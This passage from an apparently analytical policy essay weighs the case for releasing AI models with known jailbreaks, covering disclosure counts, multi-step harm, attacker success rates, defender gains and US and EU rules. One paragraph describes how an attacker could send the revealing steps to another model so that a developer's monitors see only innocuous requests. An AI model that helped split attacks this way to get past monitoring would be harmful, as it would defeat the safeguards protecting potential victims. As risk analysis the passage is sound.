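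These counts measure disclosure, so an agent with no published results may still have passed careful tests. Staufer and colleagues also left out the safeguards of the underlying models. Most of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models and presumably inherit some protection from them. But the agent's builder chooses its tools and instructions, which can weaken trained refusals. The model's developer may never see the finished agent, and the builder may never see the developer's monitors, so neither could write a complete safety case alone.

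### Releasing a model with known jailbreaks

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after the AI Security Institute had jailbroken it in every round of testing and predicted that more jailbreaks would be found. The main argument for releasing such a model is that severe harm takes many successful steps, the developer can block or notice each one, and broad access helps defenders more than attackers. If all three claims are true, the developer should manage jailbreaks rather than withhold the model because of them.

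The fact that severe harm usually takes many steps is more reassuring about novices than about skilled attackers. A novice may need the model's help with most of the steps, but a more skilled attacker may need it for only one. For example, a criminal group that can already move through a bank's network undetected, and lacks only a way in, could get what it needs from a single exploit. Clymer and colleagues likewise find their safety case hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm.

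The developer's chance of blocking or noticing each step depends partly on the jailbreak. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. The developer could suspend an account after several failed attempts, but an attacker with a universal jailbreak may not fail at all.

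An attacker can also use an open-weight model, or a competitor's less protected one, for the steps that would reveal the attack, and send OpenAI's model only requests that its monitors would have no reason to block. This works only if the other model is capable enough to carry out those steps, which is more likely when the target is a poorly protected payroll server than when it is a power grid.

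The many flaws that Anthropic's Glasswing partners found support the claim about defenders. However, Anthropic selected those partners, so their results are better evidence for trusted access than for public release. Most of the flaws are also still unpatched. An attacker with a similar model can look for the same flaws and needs only one that still works.

Public access also helps defenders, especially small teams that will never join a vetting programme or that need help in the middle of an attack, as Hugging Face did. But the Glasswing figures don't compare what defenders gain with what attackers gain. The claim is also much weaker in biology, because a software company can send out a patch within days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer.

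Open-weight models also provide an argument for release, since a new model adds little risk if attackers can already get the same help for free. In the invented example, suppose better open models doubled the novices' chance of success without the developer's model, from 0.2% to 0.4% a month. The harm added by the developer's model would fall from $440 million to $260 million, but the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.81 to 1.00 a year. Each developer's safety case would therefore become easier to pass even though the total danger had increased.

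One developer can't solve this by improving its own stack, so legal requirements that apply to all developers matter. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require an outside audit. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them adversarially and reduce those risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions. Neither law sets a maximum for the risk that remains. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf that the company wants Congress to pass mandatory national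 safety requirements based on capability, and will support state laws until then.
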